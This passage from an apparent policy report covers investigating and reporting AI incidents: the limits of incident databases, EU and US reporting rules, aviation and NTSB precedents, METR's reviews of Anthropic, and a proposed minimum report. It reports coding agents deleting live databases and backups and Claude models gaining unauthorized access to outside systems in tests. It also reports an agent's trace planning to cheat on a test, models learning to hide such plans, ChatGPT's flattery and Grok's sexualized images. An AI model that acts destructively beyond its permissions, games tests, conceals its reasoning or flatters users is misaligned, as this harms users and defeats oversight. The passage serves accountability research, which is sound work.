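Several entries together can reveal a pattern, even though a single entry rarely explains an incident. The Replit entry refers to a similar incident in July 2025, when Google's command-line agent reportedly deleted a user's files. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another from March 2026, when Claude Code deleted a website's live infrastructure and backups while moving the site to a new server for its owner, Alexey Grigorev. Together with PocketOS in April and the case reported in Russia in July, these make at least five such deletions in about a year, by agents from several vendors.

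Excessive permissions are again a more promising explanation for the whole group than a fault in one model, because the agents ran on different models. None of the five records proves this, but an investigator can use them together to decide what to ask the next vendor. A collection of records with little detail can therefore suggest a management-level cause even when no single record mentions one.

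A reader has to ignore much of the classification to find this pattern, though. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to "the AI agent's autonomous decision" in its machine-written explanation. Seven weeks earlier, the monitor had attributed Grigorev's loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". The two events were very similar, but sorting them by these explanations would put one under the model and the other under its users. The PocketOS entry has fields for industry, type of harm and business function, but none for how the agent got its access. It also lists real estate as one of the industries, although the company makes software for car-rental businesses.

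Counts of database records can mislead because one incident may have several entries. The OECD's monitor has at least four for Grok's sexualized images, from *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026) on 2 January to *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) on 23 January. The AIID mostly keeps the episode together as Incident 1329, with 27 reports, but it has a separate entry, *Incident 1385*, for images of Renée Good, a woman killed in Minneapolis, which the editors note is part of the larger incident. Separate entries are reasonable for recording each person harmed, but an analyst measuring how often a safeguard fails would count the same failure several times.

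Conversely, one entry can cover many accidents with different causes. Paeth and colleagues say that reports on cars of the same model sometimes combine many crashes without the details needed to tell them apart.

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't give a rate. Five database deletions in a year would be alarming if a thousand people let agents manage live databases, and much less so if ten million did. The public incident databases don't record how often the same systems worked without trouble, or how often a safeguard stopped them in time.

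The most serious problem for multi-level analysis is that reporters find some causes much more easily than others. Suppose that, out of 1,000 incidents, a visible software error contributed to 300 and a manager's decision to ignore a warning contributed to 300. If reporters learn of the error in 80 percent of those cases and of the ignored warning in 5 percent, the database will contain 240 software errors and 15 ignored warnings. Software errors will look 16 times as common as ignored warnings, although they were equally common.

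Collecting more articles of the same kind doesn't help. With 10,000 incidents the totals would be 2,400 and 150, still a ratio of 16 to 1, and the larger sample would only make that wrong ratio look more certain. Researchers could correct for the difference if they knew how often reporters miss each kind of cause, but to find out they would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of incidents, including what managers knew.

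## What reporting rules and investigators would have to provide

Investigators can establish what managers knew only if somebody kept the records and has to hand them over. Several governments now require companies to report AI incidents, but the reports mostly concern the system and the harm. An AcciMap based on these reports would have almost as little in its upper half as one based on press articles.

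### The evidence for each level

| System level | Evidence an analyst needs | Example from the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Drafts of laws and policies, and the advice behind them | Successive versions of the Robodebt cabinet proposal |
| Regulators and standards bodies | Permits, inspection records and correspondence with the company | Notes of Cruise's meetings with officials |
| Company management | Release approvals, budgets, staffing figures, risk assessments and objections from staff | Who launched the GPT-4o update, and what they had read |
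| Technical and operational management | Test plans and results, permissions, approvals of changes, complaints and near misses | xAI's reviews of changes to Grok's prompt |
| People and processes at the time | Users' prompts, shift records, video and interviews | The video of Uber's operator |
| Model, equipment and surroundings | Model version, system prompt, configuration, logs and reasoning traces | The command that deleted Lemkin's database |

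A company that develops and runs its own system holds most of the evidence for the lower four levels. Developers often change a chatbot's model, prompt and filters, so a saved conversation quickly loses much of its value without a record of the version that produced it. To interpret a reasoning trace, an investigator also needs to know how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent whose trace openly set out a plan to cheat on a programming test, but they also cite evidence that models can learn to hide such plans if developers penalize the plans in training.

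Management records usually last longer, but witnesses can become harder to reach, as they did after Cruise's layoffs.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, which supervises products. High-risk systems include software that public authorities use to decide on welfare benefits. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count as serious incidents. Providers have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents.

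The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start date for this reporting duty. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 isn't in the new timetable, so the reporting duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the one that determines which systems are high-risk, so the duty seems to have nothing to cover until that rule applies.

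The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A welfare agency that introduced an AI system in 2027 might therefore have three years to comply.

The Commission's draft template contains two open questions about causes: what went wrong with the system, and what the likely cause is. The provider can leave the definitive root cause for a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers. OpenAI could have answered both questions about ChatGPT's flattery by describing its reward signals, without mentioning the testers who had doubts.

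Article 73 does contain a useful rule on preserving evidence. The provider must investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule suits a factory machine better than a chatbot, because engineers usually stop a chatbot's harmful behaviour by changing it at once. If they saved a copy of the faulty version first, they could fix the chatbot and still preserve the evidence.

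### The root-cause duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show compliance. Commitment 9 of the code sets the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. A final report is due within 60 days of the end of the incident. The Commission published a matching template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

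This is the only current rule that requires a root cause analysis by name. Ezell and colleagues, reviewing the third draft, objected that the EU had not described how to do one or what information to use. The final code is a little more specific. The company has to describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, and the factors behind those outputs, such as users' inputs and failures of safeguards. It may also add data on near misses if they form a pattern connected to the incident.

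The root cause analysis starts from the model's outputs, so it is likely to focus on the model, although a conscientious company could include a management decision in the chain of events. An analysis of the images Grok edited to undress people could stop at a missing filter and still satisfy the code, without explaining who had approved the image editor or why nobody had enforced the company's policy.

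### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
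- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no harm, so California's law covers one type of near miss that Article 73 leaves out. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report needs to include only a date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, but the state will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027.

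New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same definition and a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Three days is long enough to warn officials but too short to explain much, so a regulator who wants to know the causes will have to request more information later.

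Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will be the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could see approvals and risk assessments before anything goes wrong, when managers have less reason to be defensive. But an audit of a company's general practices is unlikely to explain a particular incident.

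### Two proposals for fuller reports

The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria, which governments can adopt voluntarily. People filing a report specify whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, model or system. CSET, the Georgetown research group, has proposed mandatory reporting that would cover near misses. Companies would attach technical documents and describe the context and the severity of the harm, including whether anyone could remedy it. CSET's researchers also want the public to be able to report voluntarily.

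This table compares the rules and proposals. The third column lists the levels a company could leave out and still complete the report.

| Rule or proposal | Information about causes | Levels it may leave empty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | What went wrong and the likely cause | Government, regulators, both management levels | Excluded |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Chain of events; root cause of the model's outputs | Government, regulators, company management | Optional supporting data |
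| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | A short description | Any level that the description omits | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk |
| OECD's 29 criteria | Direct or contributing cause; human, data, model and system failures | Government, regulators, company management | Separate, as hazards |
| CSET's proposal | Technical documents and context | Government, regulators, much of company management | Included |

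Few of the six cases would clearly have led to a report even if all these laws had been in force. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules, and neither car used a frontier model. Robodebt's purpose is on the EU's high-risk list, but the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. ChatGPT's flattery would have been reportable in Europe only if it had seriously harmed somebody's health, and the Replit deletion did too little lasting damage. Grok's images are the most likely to have required a report, because they may have breached laws protecting fundamental rights.

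### The AI Office's new powers

The 2026 amendments probably helped investigators more than any of the reporting templates did. They made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of systems inside very large online platforms, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ChatGPT appears to belong to the first group and Grok on X to the second. The office also receives serious-incident reports from these providers.

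Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, ask staff for explanations, and record their answers. They can also order a company to keep documents and to explain how its system works. A company may ignore a simple request for information, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. If a formal decision requires the information, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. A company that keeps refusing faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

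The AI Office could use these powers to find out who approved Grok's image editor, but it has them to enforce the AI Act and may use the information only for that purpose. Its published decisions will include the parties, the main content and any penalty, but may not explain the causes of the incident. Its staff would have little reason to pursue a company's bad decision that broke no rule. Cruise's lawyers had instructions that limited them in much the same way.

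### Precedents from other industries

The NTSB is the obvious model for an investigator whose main job is to explain. It can compel evidence but can't fine or regulate anyone. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to fear from the NTSB's conclusions than from a prosecutor's. Manufacturers and operators can join the fact-finding as "parties", because they understand their own equipment, but they don't write the analysis. The drawback of this arrangement showed in the Uber investigation, when the NTSB accepted the company's explanation of its braking rules.

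Close to 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The NTSB also chooses which road crashes to investigate and takes only a tiny share of them, so it could spend a year and a half on one death in Tempe and examine the company's management and the state's rules. An AI investigator would need the same freedom to turn cases down.

Aviation's confidential reporting system collects reports of the mistakes and near misses that can precede accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took it over the next year because pilots were reluctant to confess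 mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who reports within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, although accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter for details before they remove the name. Such a system directly remedies the loss of feedback that worried Rasmussen. At an AI company, it could have given the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o a place to report their concerns, and it could collect complaints that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, because perhaps only a dozen people could know why a company shortened a model's tests.

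NHTSA has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. Companies must report a crash if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause. This trigger is better than the one in Article 73, where a provider may use part of its 15 days to decide whether its system was responsible. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version and the description of the crash, which are the most useful parts for an analyst. The form covers the vehicle, the road and the people involved, but not management.

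The order's greatest success in the six cases was the penalties for Cruise's incomplete reports. A reporting form creates a statement that somebody can later compare with the records, even though it doesn't make a company honest.

Researchers designed the Understanding and Preventing Led Outdoor Accidents Data System (UPLOADS) around the AcciMap for Australian organizations that run outdoor activities such as school camps and canoe trips. Staff record injuries and near misses, and their organization then codes the contributory factors by level, from participants and equipment up to government. Researchers combine the anonymized records in one AcciMap, where they can find that factors that looked accidental in a single case are common.

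Goode, Salmon and colleagues found that this coding scheme was not yet reliable enough. The people who fill in the forms also have limited knowledge of the higher levels. An instructor can report that a group was too large, and a manager may know that the budget allowed only one instructor, but neither is likely to know why the education department set the funding as it did. UPLOADS therefore supports the idea of collecting factors by level, but AI incident reporting would need other informants for the higher levels.

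### How unpublished evidence changed METR's judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to giving an outside look at a leading AI company's files. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the danger from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the company's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version.

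They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to good safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An analyst with only the public version could have reached the same overall verdict but misjudged the monitoring, which would belong at the level of technical and operational management.

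The reviewers saw the company's report but not the data behind it, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In November METR published two assessments that used far more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

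METR handled this better than most confidential reviews. It had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR on what that evidence means, especially since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Outside review can also improve a company's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, when it was collecting transcripts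 for METR and noticed a set the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident dated from January, so the transcripts were about seven months old. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Test transcripts are a different kind of record, but a company that kept them for only six months would no longer have had the ones needed to find this incident.

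The same outside partner supplied all four tests. This suggests an organizational factor contributed to the incidents, in how the two companies checked that a simulation was isolated. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. METR's central questions are about the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Those questions are useful when a model breaks into a computer, but an investigator should also ask who was responsible for checking the network connection.

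### What fuller reports would cost

Lawyers will advise a company to write as little as possible if a plaintiff can read the report. The Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, but others can still use the facts in it. Stronger protection disadvantages victims and prosecutors, as it did when admissions about Robodebt were inadmissible. The NTSB's compromise seems reasonable for AI. Courts can't use the agency's conclusions in a claim for damages, but anyone with a legal right to the logs and emails can still get them.

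Security is a reason to delay publishing some details. Until other developers have fixed the same flaw, a report on how an agent escaped its test environment also shows how to repeat the escape, and a government office that collects such reports becomes a target for hackers. But companies will also use security as an excuse to withhold information, so an investigator should see everything and decide what to withhold, which METR could not do. Users' privacy needs similar care, since a prompt may contain medical details or a client's secrets. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names.

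Duplicate reports also waste time. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the AI Act already reduces them for financial firms, which report major computer failures under another law and need to file separate AI incident reports only when fundamental rights are involved. That may save work, but it splits the record of similar failures between two authorities.

Thorough investigations take a lot of staff time, but shallow ones can mislead. If an agency has ten investigators and a full investigation occupies two of them for a year, it can complete five a year. If one investigator instead spends two days on each report, the agency can get through about 1,100 a year, but the investigators will mostly record what the company or the newspapers have already said.

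A short review with access to internal records is a better use of some of that time. If two investigators spend two weeks on each case, 30 cases take 120 weeks of investigator time, a little over a quarter of what the agency has in a year. The cases have to be a random sample. If managers had ignored a warning in nine of the 30, the true share among all reported incidents would probably be between 17 and 48 percent. That range is wide but far above the 1.5 percent a database would show if reporters learned of only one ignored warning in 20.

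### A minimum report

A company already has the facts needed to fill in most of the following fields. The first three should be due within days and the rest within about two months.

1. What happened, when it began, when the company found out, and who was harmed or nearly harmed.
2. The model, its version and system prompt, and the tools and permissions it had.
3. Which records the company has preserved, and for how long.
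4. Changes in the past year to the system, its safeguards, and the number of people supervising it.
5. Tests of the behaviour that caused the harm, with their results, or a statement that there were none.
6. The job title of whoever approved the release or rule involved, and the evidence they had seen.
7. Earlier warnings, complaints and near misses, with dates and the people who received them.
8. Other organizations that supplied, tested, used or supervised the system.
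9. What the company had told regulators about this risk, and any permit conditions or exemptions.
10. The contributory factors, each marked "known" or "possible", with the evidence for it.

Uber would have had to disclose in field 4 that it had removed the second operator. OpenAI would have had to mention its testers' doubts in field 7, and Cruise would have had to identify in field 6 who had approved the pullover rule. Job titles are enough at this stage, since publishing names would encourage people to blame one employee before an investigation. The public could see fields 1, 2, 8 and 10 after a security and privacy check, and the rest would go to investigators.

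The report would still leave most of the government level blank, because a company rarely knows why a ministry acted as it did. It also wouldn't prevent deliberate lying. The officials who misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt could just as easily have left the 2014 legal advice out of field 7. False answers therefore have to carry a penalty, and somebody with compulsory powers has to check a few reports against the original files.

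### Which incidents to investigate fully

An agency should publish its rule for choosing cases in advance, or it will tend to follow the headlines. It could open a full investigation when an incident meets any of these conditions:

- somebody died or was seriously injured, or more than 1,000 people lost money, benefits or legal rights;
- it harmed people and repeated a failure that the company had promised to prevent;
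- it would have met the first condition if luck, or a single alert person, hadn't prevented the harm;
- a short review of a randomly chosen report found that somebody with the authority to prevent the harm had set aside a warning.

The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and an agency with more staff could lower it. Under this rule, the Uber and Cruise crashes and Robodebt would have qualified immediately. Grok would have qualified by July 2025, when a bad instruction reached the public two months after xAI had promised stricter reviews. An investigation could then have begun five months before the image editor appeared. ChatGPT's flattery and the Replit deletion would have depended on the random draw. If the draw had picked both, reviewers would probably have sent only the flattery for full investigation, because OpenAI's testers had said something felt wrong.
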